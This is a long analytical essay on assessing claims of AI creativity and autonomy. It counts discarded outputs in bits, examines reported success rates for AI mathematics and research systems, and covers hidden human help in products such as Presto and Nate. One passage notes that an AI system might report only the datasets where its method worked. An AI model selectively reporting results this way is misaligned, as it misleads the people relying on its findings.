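In the same paper he conceded that AARON was creative "with respect to both color and form". In 2010 he called his exchange with it an example of machine creativity, "albeit a small one". Creativity in the human sense would require a machine to have a self.

Most of the contradictions disappear once we replace the words with what they mean. Cohen said in both 1976 and 2009 that AARON was creative in the sense of producing original images in large numbers, but he consistently denied that it was creative in the sense of revising its own standards. *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art without Artists?* (2019) reports that Cohen refused to ascribe creativity to AARON, which is accurate only if creativity means revising one's own standards.

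By 2010 Harold Cohen had changed his view of credit. He now thought it wrong to divide it between himself and the program, because the creativity lay in "the dialog between program and programmer". This is harder to check than his earlier claims, because he didn't explain what the dialog consisted of. In *The Trouble with Terminology*, Paul Cohen (2026) calls the passage a rare failure in his father's writing and suggests a plainer version, in which Harold wrote some code and AARON answered with some pictures.

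Museums have given the program more credit than Cohen did. The Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* presents the software as "the central creative force" behind the works. The Computer History Museum's *Can Computers Create?* calls AARON "the artist" and states that, after the early outlines that Cohen coloured by hand, later generations "did all the work". But the painting named on the same page, *Meeting on Gauguin's Beach*, is an oil on canvas from 1988, when AARON couldn't colour. At the end of his life, Cohen coloured AARON's drawings himself, using a finger on a seven-foot touch screen (Cohen, 2016).

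### The Portrait of Edmond de Belamy

In October 2018, Christie's sold a print titled *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred picture of an imaginary man, for $432,500 against an initial estimate of $10,000. The seller was Obvious, a Paris collective whose three members had backgrounds in machine learning, business and economics. Cohen's works typically sold for less than 1% of that price.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produced the image. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into a picture. The discriminator, *D*, receives both real pictures, *x*, and generated ones, and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real. Training adjusts the two networks against each other according to this formula, where E stands for an average:

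> min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. If real portraits score 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the total is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2), or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than give every picture 0.5, the total falls to about −1.39. After training, anyone can feed new random numbers into the generator and get a new picture.

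Obvious printed this formula at the bottom of the portrait in place of a signature. Christie's told readers that the picture was "not the product of a human mind" and that its creator was an artificial intelligence, "an algorithm defined by that algebraic formula". But the formula only defines the contest between the two networks, and it would be the same if they were trained on pictures of cats. They produced a portrait because somebody supplied portraits to train them on.

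Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, list the people this account omits. Ian Goodfellow invented the GAN, and Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala developed the type used for the portrait. The training pictures were Renaissance paintings from WikiArt, an online collection. Robbie Barrat had published code he wrote for producing Renaissance-style images, which Obvious apparently used with light changes. Obvious then selected, printed, marketed and sold the result. Obvious received all the money, though Barrat's open-source licence allowed it to use his code this way.

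Barrat suspected that Obvious had used his trained networks as well as his code. He had put both online, and he said Obvious almost immediately began producing work identical to the networks' output. If he was right, Barrat had also made the training choices. The artist Tom White generated similar images with Barrat's code to show that Obvious could have done the same, but this doesn't prove that it did. One of White's images is on the cover of Zeilinger (2021), *Tactical Entanglements*.

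Obvious announced that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". A Christie's spokesperson described AI as a tool that artists already used but, in the same statement, promised a work "entirely" realised by an algorithm. Taken literally, that promise is false, though the software did contribute to the picture. McCormack and colleagues' comparison of the GAN to a word processor seems too dismissive to me, since a typist chooses every word of a letter and nobody at Obvious chose where to put the man's nose.

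### What the word "agent" does to credit and blame

Epstein and colleagues tested whether such language matters. In their first experiment, people read about the making of an AI artwork that either sold at a prestigious auction house or led to a fine for breaching copyright. They rated how responsible each party was and answered four questions about how human-like the AI seemed. Participants whose scores for human-likeness were above the median gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 4.75, and the rest gave it 3.03. This is only a correlation, and people who already hold machines responsible may also describe them as human-like.

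The second experiment, which had about 320 participants judging by the published statistics, varied how the AI was described. Some participants read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that took actions of its own. All participants then rated responsibility, as in the first experiment, and divided $400,000, as an award or a fine, among the people involved.

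The agent version raised the responsibility attributed to the AI by roughly 0.3 standard deviations and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm by a little under 0.4, while lowering the human artist's by 0.4. The artist's share of the money fell by about 0.6 standard deviations and the technologist's rose by 0.5, both larger shifts than in responsibility. These sizes are estimates from the published *t* values, assuming groups of equal size. There was no clear change for the curator who picked the work or for the crowd whose pictures trained the system. The shifts in responsibility for the AI, the artist and the technologist didn't depend on whether the outcome was good or bad, so the wording affected blame as well as credit.

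Epstein and colleagues give a *p*-value of 0.0004 for the extra responsibility attributed to the AI. This looks like an error, because their *t* value of 2.59 corresponds to about 0.005 on a one-sided test. The result is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Calling the AI an agent moved credit from the person who used the system to the person who built it, so it didn't hide all the humans involved. In the Belamy case, that shift might have helped Barrat. But the participants had a list of everyone involved, which readers of Christie's description lacked.

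The agent version in the experiment used more human-like words and also described the AI as acting more independently. Participants may have been responding to the words, or they may have reasonably given less credit to an artist who seemed to have done less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. People do respond to facts about how a system works. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment in which 1,802 people in four countries generally gave users more credit for a good text if the language model had learned from the users' own earlier writing.

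### Whether to keep the words

Paul Cohen proposes a "constructive stance", under which artists can call a program "creative" or "bold" if they say which behaviour justifies the word. An artist who calls a program bold might add that it "selects from the upper end of a distribution of color saturation values". Cohen contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. Cohen finds the intentional stance too permissive for this purpose because it makes it easy to say that a program wants to help without saying what the program does.

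His best argument is the history of the word "learning", which was vague when AI researchers borrowed it from psychology. They built hundreds of programs that learned in different ways, compared them, and developed precise terms for how learning succeeds and fails. "Creativity" might become precise in the same way.

The opposing view is that words like these mislead people even when a definition follows. Cohen himself offers some evidence for this, pointing out that "collaborate" leads us to infer, without noticing, that a program shares our goals and knows what we are doing. If we draw these inferences unconsciously, a definition may come too late to prevent them. Epstein and colleagues also cite a concern that human-like language makes it harder to hold powerful people to account for what they do with technology. Their experiment can't settle the dispute, because neither version put a word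 of agency next to its definition.

A definition can also be too easy to satisfy. If "decides" means "draws a random number", then rolling dice counts as deciding. Harold Cohen's test for creativity required a program to be able to change its own criteria. The test was useful because a program could fail it, as AARON did.

The constructive stance works well enough in a technical paper, where the word appears with its definition. It works much less well in a headline or an auction catalogue, where an editor will keep "creative" and cut the saturation values. In those settings, it is safer to describe the operation in the sentence itself.

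### Rewriting a press sentence

In an Agence France-Presse report on the Belamy sale, Pierre Fautrel of Obvious said the software first "understood the rules of portraiture" using Goodfellow's algorithm, and then "generated a series of new images by itself".

"Understood" refers to training, which adjusted the numbers inside the generator until its pictures scored better with the discriminator. Training works even if nobody has found a rule of portraiture in those numbers, so the description should not use "understood".

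"Generated" can stay, because it describes what the network did with the random numbers. "By itself" is true of that calculation and of little else. The sentence also names Goodfellow, whose method was several steps removed from the portrait, and omits Barrat, whose code was much closer to it. A corrected version might read:

The software trained on old paintings, using code written largely by Robbie Barrat. It then turned random numbers into new images, and Obvious chose which portraits to print.

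This version is about as long as the original, so the original didn't need words that imply agency to save space. "After training" doesn't specify who did the training, which is appropriate because Barrat's suspicion is unresolved. Readers would still want to know how many images Obvious looked at before choosing.

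## Counting the outputs that people discarded

Someone looking at the portrait of Edmond de Belamy can't tell how many images the art collective Obvious looked at before printing it. Choosing among outputs is part of making the work, so to judge a claim of autonomy we need to know what people discarded. Composers were already choosing from computer output in the 1950s, and their cases show how easily a person's choices can be mistaken for the program's work.

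### Music from rules and fragments

Lejaren Hiller, a chemist who also composed, and his colleague Leonard Isaacson programmed the University of Illinois's ILLIAC computer to produce a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite* (1957). For much of the piece, the program drew random numbers that stood for notes and tested each note against a set of rules. In the early movements these were textbook rules of strict counterpoint, such as limits on how far a melody may leap. If a note broke a rule, the program drew another, and if it reached a dead end, it restarted the passage. The last movement used Markov chains, in which the chance of each note depends on what came before, as in our imaginary composer's folk-song program.

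The many notes that ILLIAC rejected shouldn't count as outputs that people discarded. Hiller and Isaacson wrote the rules before the run, so those rejections were an effect of built-in knowledge. The two men made their selection later, when they chose samples from a larger body of output and put them in order to make the quartet. They also turned the printout into notation for four string players and added tempo and dynamics to the early movements. The amount of music they left out matters a good deal if they searched for the best passages, but if they took passages more or less as they came, they selected very little.

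David Cope's programs sounded much more like the work of a human composer. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence challenges what it means to be creative*, Cope first tried out algorithms on paper and moved to computers in 1981 to get past a case of composer's block. The result was Experiments in Musical Intelligence, often called Emmy, which imitated Bach, Mozart, Chopin and others. In outline, it worked like this:

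1. Cope chose a group of scores by one composer and put them into a database.
2. The program cut the scores into short fragments and recorded which notes followed each one.
3. It looked for patterns that recurred in several of the composer's works, which Cope called signatures, and kept them whole.
4. It built a new piece by joining fragments. Each fragment had to begin on the notes that had followed the previous one in the original, but it could come from a different work.
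5. Labels for the function of each passage, such as preparing for a phrase or completing it, helped the program give the piece an overall shape.

When a listener admires a bar in one of Emmy's Bach imitations, Bach himself may have written that bar. The tests for built-in knowledge that we applied to BACON would suit this question. Cope also chose which pieces went to performers and record companies, so concert audiences heard only the ones he selected.

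Geraint Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, reviewed Cope's *Computer Models of Musical Creativity* in 2008 and objected that nobody could check the published account. Cope had not described the full system in enough detail for other researchers to rebuild it, so they could not tell how much of the music came from the program and how much from Cope.

In his defence, Cope had published several long books about his methods, some with code for smaller demonstration programs, and he thought people should judge the music by listening to it. He had also put 5,000 chorales in the style of Bach on his website. I think this is the best part of his defence, because anyone can pick twenty at random and hear what the program typically produced. The chorales don't help anyone judge the longer works, such as the sonatas and concertos. In the early 2000s Cope retired Emmy and destroyed its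 databases, partly because people did not value music in endless supply. After that, nobody could run the full program to see how often it produced something worth performing.

Comparing a program's rejected drafts to a composer's discarded sketches gives the person who rejected them credit for some of the composing. A defender of Cope might make this comparison, arguing that all composers discard material and that nobody asks how many sketches Beethoven threw away. But Beethoven gets credit for both writing and rejecting his sketches because he did both, whereas here the program writes the drafts and a person rejects most of them.

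### Racter and the Guardian's robot

The cover of *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984) called it the first book ever written by a computer. William Chamberlain, who developed the program Racter with Thomas Etter, said in the introduction that the computer had written the rest of the book.

Buyers of the commercial version of Racter found that its conversation rambled far more than the book did. In 1993 the programmer Jorn Barger, who had studied Racter's programming language, argued that the book was "largely prefab". People had written elaborate templates for it, and the program filled in the gaps. Chamberlain then chose which results to print.

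Writing templates and choosing which outputs to print are separate kinds of human help, and a checker could find one and miss the other. One of the book's best-known sentences is "More than iron, more than lead, more than gold I need electricity." Suppose it came from a template with four gaps, three for metals and one for something the speaker needs. (This is an invented reconstruction, not Racter's actual code.) The program would have chosen four words. A person would have supplied the rhythm, the repetition and the idea of a speaker who needs something, which are most of what makes the sentence memorable. If Chamberlain had printed every sentence the program produced, there would have been no discarded outputs to count, but the cover would still have overstated the computer's part.

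In September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The robot was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The newspaper explained in a note below the article that the model had produced eight different essays from the same instructions. Editors had taken the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of them. The newspaper added that this had taken less time than editing many human contributors' work. The note contradicted the headline, but it disclosed how many essays the model had produced, which few people making such claims did at the time.

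### Measuring selection in bits

A common measure of how much someone chose is the number of bits. One bit is a choice between two equal options. Someone who picks one output from 1,000 could do it by halving the pile about ten times, so the choice is worth about ten bits. In general:

> selection from *N* outputs = log₂(*N*) bits

The composer who kept one melody out of 300 supplied log₂(300), or about 8.2, bits of information by choosing it, while a person who publishes the only output supplies none this way. Each doubling of the number of outputs adds one bit, so the difference between 500 and 1,000 discarded drafts matters much less than the difference between one and twenty.

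The formula also shows why splicing matters. If the Guardian had printed one of the eight essays whole, the choice would have been worth three bits. Suppose instead that each essay had ten sections and the editors chose the best version of each. Those ten choices would be worth 30 bits, the same as picking one essay out of about a billion. Rearranging the sections would add up to another 22 bits. The number of sections is invented, and real essays don't line up so neatly, but anyone who can mix outputs has far more control than someone who must take one as it is.

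The total doesn't show how much the machine needed the help, which a judge of autonomy usually wants to know. That also requires the pass rate, the share of outputs that were good enough. For example, two programs might each write 1,000 tunes, from which a person keeps one.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Tunes good enough to perform | 5 | 500 |
| Pass rate | 0.5% | 50% |
| Bits needed to reach a good tune | 7.6 | 1.0 |
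| Bits spent choosing among good tunes | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The third row is log₂(1/pass rate). The person using Program A is mostly discarding failures, while the person using Program B is mostly choosing by taste, because half of Program B's outputs are already acceptable. The totals are the same, and the audience may hear the same tune in both cases. A program with Program A's pass rate has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one good tune in 1,000 attempts, so a single good tune is almost no evidence of which program produced it.

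In 2012, Colton and Wiggins proposed a form of pass rate called the curation coefficient, which is the share of a program's outputs that its owner would be happy to show to other people. The measure is simple, but the owner sets the standard, so a developer with low standards gets a high coefficient. It also ignores variety, so a program that writes the same pleasant tune every time would score 100%.

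Bits don't measure the skill or labour that went into a choice. A great editor and someone choosing at random both supply about ten bits when they pick one of 1,000 poems. Picking one of 1,000 pictures after an hour of glancing at them supplies as many bits as picking one of 1,000 novels after years of reading. If most of the outputs are near copies of each other, log₂(*N*) also exaggerates how much choice there was. It is best to treat the figure as an upper limit on what the choice could have contributed, and to ask separately who chose and what they knew.

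### Comparing the choice with the whole work

Some researchers have tried to measure the human share of a text directly. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from the idea that an improbable text contains more information than a predictable one. Let *y* be the text and *x* what the person typed in. They define:

> human contribution = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)] / *I*(*y*)

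*I*(*y*) measures, in bits, how unlikely the language model is to produce the text without instructions. *I*(*y*|*x*) is the same measure when the model has the person's input. If a poem measures 400 bits without the prompt and 300 with it, the prompt accounts for 100 of the 400 bits, so the human contribution is 25%.

Xie and colleagues tested this on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They gave models a full human text to polish, a summary, a title or just a subject, and the scores fell in that order, as they should. Human annotators who compared 1,500 pairs of cases agreed with the measure about 96% of the time, but the pairs were fairly easy because the team included only those whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

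The formula doesn't count selection. If a person generates 1,000 poems from the same prompt and keeps the best, that poem's score doesn't change. We could add the ten bits for that choice by hand, which would raise the human share from 25% to 27.5%. The increase is small because the measure is about how much of the text's information came from a person, and ten bits is a small part of 400. It seems too small if the other 999 poems were dull, since a choice worth only a few bits can determine how good the result is. The measure also depends on the model's own probabilities, which an outsider often can't get, and it would credit a person with a high contribution for pasting in somebody else's poem. I would use it to compare ways of working with one model, not to settle who wrote something.

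### Failures that nobody announces

In mathematics, the discarded outputs are usually failed proofs. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that much of the public evidence about AI's abilities has a severe reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that people often leave out the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human help. In a social media post that January, Tao (2026) had explained that a company that makes no progress on a problem has little reason to report it, and that fewer people share the news if it does. Even the failures that a company reports may therefore never reach the public.

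Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a useful case because its developers reported the failures. In December 2025 they ran it on all 700 problems that a public database of Erdős's questions then listed as open. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia offered answers that might be correct to 212 problems and nothing usable for the other 488. Mathematicians could not give a definite grade to 12 of the 212 answers, often because the question was too open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős intended. The other 50 relied on a reading he plainly hadn't intended, often one that made the problem trivial.

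| Result | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new, in full or in part | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A press office could truthfully report a success rate of 31.5% or 0.6%, but neither figure suits every purpose. A mathematician deciding how far to trust an answer from Aletheia needs the last column, while one deciding whether to try it on a favourite problem needs the column before it.

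*From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proof. The 13 include cases where Aletheia only found an existing solution in the literature, and the 700 come from the database's labels, which nobody had independently confirmed. The paper also counts five of the 13 as new. Feng and colleagues count four, and they describe their count as an upper limit on novelty, so such disagreements are to be expected.

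We can also use bits to divide the discarding between Aletheia and the people. Getting from 700 problems to 13 good answers took about 5.8 bits. Aletheia accounted for 1.7 of them by declining to answer, assuming it held back nothing good, and the mathematicians accounted for the other 4.0. Non-specialists among them quickly thinned out the candidates before experts looked at the rest. The measure is most misleading here, because it gives a small number to choices that hardly anyone could have made correctly.

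The same test applies to the eigenweights paper, whose interaction card left out the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues write that this paper and two others came from unplanned successes in a wider testing effort on research-level problems, and that Aletheia made no progress on most of those problems, but they give no count. This doesn't affect the claim that nobody helped Aletheia during its three exchanges, but we can't treat the paper as typical of what happens when a mathematician asks Aletheia a question.

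These figures describe a system built on a model from November 2025, and Feng and colleagues say that the model they had by January 2026 was substantially stronger. More recent announcements report larger numbers of results, and some give better information about how many problems were attempted. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted the results into 372 groups and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems.

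Dividing the 372 groups by 4,000 gives about 9%, a fair first estimate of how often the model made at least partial progress on a problem. The calculation uses groups instead of the 722 manuscripts because several manuscripts can concern the same problem. It doesn't account for how many times the model tried each problem or how OpenAI picked the 4,000. The numerator can also change as people find errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and the construction that two others relied on. Those three are a small share of the total, but they were withdrawn within a day.

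OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. Those ten may not resemble the rest unless they were chosen at random. The model is not public, so outsiders cannot run it to check, and only OpenAI can supply the denominator. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by a group of mathematicians who had received more than 600 replies to a survey, asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that are not public, but OpenAI declined.

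In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and offer a way to supply the denominator, the number of problems attempted. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, chose 68 of its 652 open problems, and the list was final before the evaluation began. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom report every result. Of the five models they tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the others solved none.

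Bloom's 3% is lower than OpenAI's 9%, but the two figures don't conflict, because the tests differed. Bloom picked problems whose solution would deserve a high-level journal, and OpenAI used a different model and budget. A model in Bloom's test may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in a form that the computer accepts. Any denominator depends on someone's choice of what to count, but Bloom made his choices in advance and published them, so nobody could drop the problems on which a model failed.

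### Choosing which machine-written papers to submit

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments on a computer and writes up the results. (King's "AI Scientist", discussed earlier, is a general category.) In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report that one of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and that nobody edited the text.

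The team submitted three papers to the workshop with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

Before that, people had filtered the system's output at three stages. They chose ideas that suited the workshop and looked feasible, then experiments that ran without errors and tested the idea, and finally write-ups without broken citations or duplicated figures. Yamada and colleagues publish the numbers, and the last column below gives the total in bits for each paper.

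| Topic of the submitted paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups | Bits of selection, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation (accepted) | 25 | 8 | 24 | 12.2 |
| Label noise | 25 (the same ones) | 6 | 7 | 10.0 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 13.7 |

The system wrote 37 papers, people submitted three, and reviewers would have accepted one. Most of the selection took place among the ideas and experiments, so counting only finished papers misses it. The selection behind the accepted paper amounts to 12.2 bits, equivalent to choosing one item from 4,800. This is an upper limit, because some experiments crashed and would have been dropped no matter who was in charge.

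Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since without it the system would have produced the same three papers in the same form, together with many worse ones. That is a good defence of the claim that the system can write an acceptable paper without human editing, but not of the claim that it can get a paper accepted without human help. Somebody would still have had to find the three good papers among the others, or submit everything and overwhelm the workshop. Some of the filtering also went beyond clerical work. A script could spot a missing citation, but deciding whether an experiment faithfully tests a hypothesis is a large part of a research supervisor's job.

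Submitting three papers instead of one also raised the chance that at least one would be accepted. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, but even if each of the system's papers had only a 20% chance, at least one of the three would get in about 49% of the time. So one acceptance in three is consistent with a system whose papers would usually be rejected, even when people submit only the best ones.

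The system could, in principle, also choose which papers to submit. The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer, and after the team adjusted the reviewer's instructions to workshop standards, it rated only the accepted paper above the acceptance threshold. The claim of autonomy would have been considerably stronger if the reviewer had picked the submissions from the start, without anyone adjusting it. Three papers are too few to tell whether it could choose reliably.

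Other teams have disclosed similar attrition. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes generating about ten ideas to get one that worked. Human reviewers removed some, and others failed to improve on the method they were meant to beat. The report also mentions a project in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 real innovations, or one in 238. When an experiment rules out an idea, as happened with some of these, the discard doesn't count as human selection, just as ILLIAC's rejected notes didn't. Such discards still belong in the denominator, since they show how many attempts a success took.

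A system can also discard results inside a single run. If it tries a method on ten datasets and writes up only the three where it worked, the paper will make the method look better than it is, even though no person selected the results. This is hard to notice from the finished paper, so a checker should ask for the logs and the code.

### Asking for a random sample

Anyone who presents a good output should be able to say how many runs there were. The count has to include every stage at which they discarded something, so "we ran it once" is incomplete if the team first tried forty problems or rewrote the prompt thirty times.

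We should then ask who chose the output and by what rule. A rule the claimant fixed beforehand, such as "the first proof that the checker accepts", is easy to describe, and someone else could apply it. An artist can reasonably choose "the one I liked best", but the artist's taste is then part of the result. If an expert chose the output, the claimant should say so, because an ordinary user of the same system may be unable to repeat the choice.

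The most useful thing to ask for is a random sample of everything the system produced. Twenty tunes would be enough to distinguish our two imagined programs. Program B would typically give us about ten good ones, while Program A would give us none nine times out of ten. A sample this small can show that a program is poor without showing exactly how poor. If none of the twenty tunes is good, we can be 95% confident that the pass rate is below about 14%, but we would need about 300 bad tunes in a row to lower that limit to 1%.

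Somebody other than the claimant should draw the sample, or the claimant should number the outputs and choose among them with a random number generator. The sample must come from the same version of the system, with the same settings, as the displayed output. Claimants often delete their failures, sometimes just to save space. If the system still exists, they can run it again in front of a witness and show everything it produces. If it no longer exists, as with Emmy, the pass rate is unknown, and the claimant can't say that the machine regularly produced pieces like this one, only that it produced this one.

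## Counting human help while the system runs

A random sample of outputs can't show whether people helped to make them, so a checker has to look for the help itself. If a hidden person corrects every tune before it leaves the machine, all twenty tunes in the sample will be good.

Audiences faced this problem with the Turk, a life-sized figure behind a cabinet that played chess against the public. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it around 1770, and Johann Maelzel later toured the United States with it. Maelzel opened the cabinet's doors before each game to show the machinery, but a strong chess player hid inside. Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in an 1836 essay that a person controlled it.

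Poe's best evidence was the conduct of the people around the machine. A man named Schlumberger travelled with the show, apparently only to help with the packing, and nobody saw him during a game. When he fell ill on an earlier visit, the exhibitions stopped. Poe also noticed that Maelzel always opened the doors in the same order, which would give a hidden person time to move between compartments. Poe's inferences from both observations were sound, and Schlumberger was the operator.

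Poe's reasoning about machines was much worse. He argued that the Turk could not be a true machine because it sometimes lost, and a true machine would win every game. But a machine can play chess imperfectly. He was also wrong about the operator, who sat in the cabinet and followed the game using magnets under the board. Poe thought the operator was inside the figure, watching the board through its chest.

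### Presto, Nate and Amazon

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. It also claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) that Presto's rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and off-site workers, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. So if restaurant staff stepped in on five orders out of 100 and off-site workers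 entered all 100, Presto could report a rate of 95% even though every order had human help.

In January 2023 an executive objected that Presto wasn't telling investors that its AI was "doing NONE of the work". This understated the AI's role, since software did recognise the speech, but it was closer to the truth than the 95%. Presto corrected its account in stages, and only after it learned of the investigation. In November 2023 it disclosed that people helped with over 70% of orders. A month later it explained that this figure covered only the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that people helped with every order at most of the others.

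Presto accepted a cease-and-desist order in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a legal blog, and wrote in the order that it had considered the company's finances. Presto had already sold its assets to a group of investors, and Mira (2025) reports in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* that the business continues under that new name.

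Nate, a shopping app, promised to complete a purchase at any online shop after a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it could do this "without human intervention". In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. The office's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. In late 2021 Nate added simpler software bots, which handled some of the orders.

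According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a parallel civil case, an employee of one investment fund made a test purchase and asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming that Nate's users represented the entire world. The employee had asked about actual orders, so these conditions should have prompted another question. The test purchase may not have shown how Nate handled ordinary orders either. The complaint alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations, and that Nate kept a list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their orders quickly.

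The investor could have run a better test by ordering from an address Nate didn't know, and ideally timing the order, because Saniger had told another fund that orders took ten seconds on average. Checking the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate would have been better still, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret.

Nate raised more than $40 million and closed in January 2023. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported Saniger's not-guilty plea that December. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case as the first over AI claims to move towards trial rather than settle. By mid-2026 the criminal court had only scheduled a status conference for 5 November, so the account above rests on allegations that no jury had tested.

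Amazon's checkout-free shops are harder to judge. Cameras and shelf sensors track what customers take, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In April 2024 The Information reported that people, many of them in India, had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon called this description of the reviewers' role inaccurate. It said they mainly labelled video to improve the system, did not watch shoppers live, and checked only a small minority of visits, when the software was unsure what someone had taken.

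The two accounts may describe different work. A reviewer who corrects a bill before Amazon charges the customer intervenes in that run, while one who labels the same video a week later adds built-in knowledge for future runs, and the machine still produced the original bill without help. Amazon could settle much of the dispute by publishing the share of bills that people examined before they became final and the share that they changed.

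### People on call for driverless cars

Developers who keep people on call may still be describing their system honestly. For example, it can be true that nobody is driving a car even if the car sometimes requests advice from a person, which is sensible when it encounters a flooded street or a police officer's hand signals.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote assistants don't watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car requests information, and the car can accept or reject their advice. Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo told Congress that they had never done so in its operations on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote assistants can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according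 to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published after an inquiry in early 2026.

Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all seven refused to say. Waymo has published its staffing, though. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, so they can't be driving the cars. If they never paused and each answer took ten seconds, they would have time for about ten answers per ride. If they spend most of the shift waiting, they may help with only one ride in a hundred.

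Even one answer from an assistant can matter. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car's ability to reject advice did not prevent this. Companies could usefully report how many requests for help their cars make per 1,000 miles, how often the answers change what the cars do, and how often the cars reject the answers.

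### Keeping a log of interventions

Those figures require a log in which every entry gives the time, the person, what they did and what changed as a result. This log would be the human part of the provenance record that King asks for. The invented log below is from a robotic laboratory that spends a weekend looking for a better catalyst.

| Time | Person | Intervention | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
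| Saturday 09:10 | Technician | Replaced an empty solvent bottle | The next experiment started 12 minutes late | Upkeep |
| Saturday 15:40 | Safety officer | Approved heating a sample to 180 °C | The experiment went ahead as the system had planned | Permission |
| Sunday 11:05 | Chemist | Pointed out that a reading came from a dirty sensor | The system dropped a false lead | Correction |
| Sunday 16:30 | Chemist | Suggested adding copper | The best catalyst contained copper | Key idea |

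A count of four interventions would be accurate but nearly useless, because the suggestion about copper may account for the whole discovery. We can recognise upkeep by asking whether someone who knew no chemistry could have done the same thing from written instructions. Permissions are harder to classify, because a person who approves everything adds little, while one who refuses three requests out of ten is steering the research. The log therefore needs to include refusals.

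Some research teams already keep such logs. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an AI system for computational materials science, sorts human help into seven categories, including missing facts, corrections to a setup and changes of goal. In its case study, people supplied the initial objective and made three local corrections. Under this report's definitions, the objective is built-in knowledge, so only the three corrections count as interventions.

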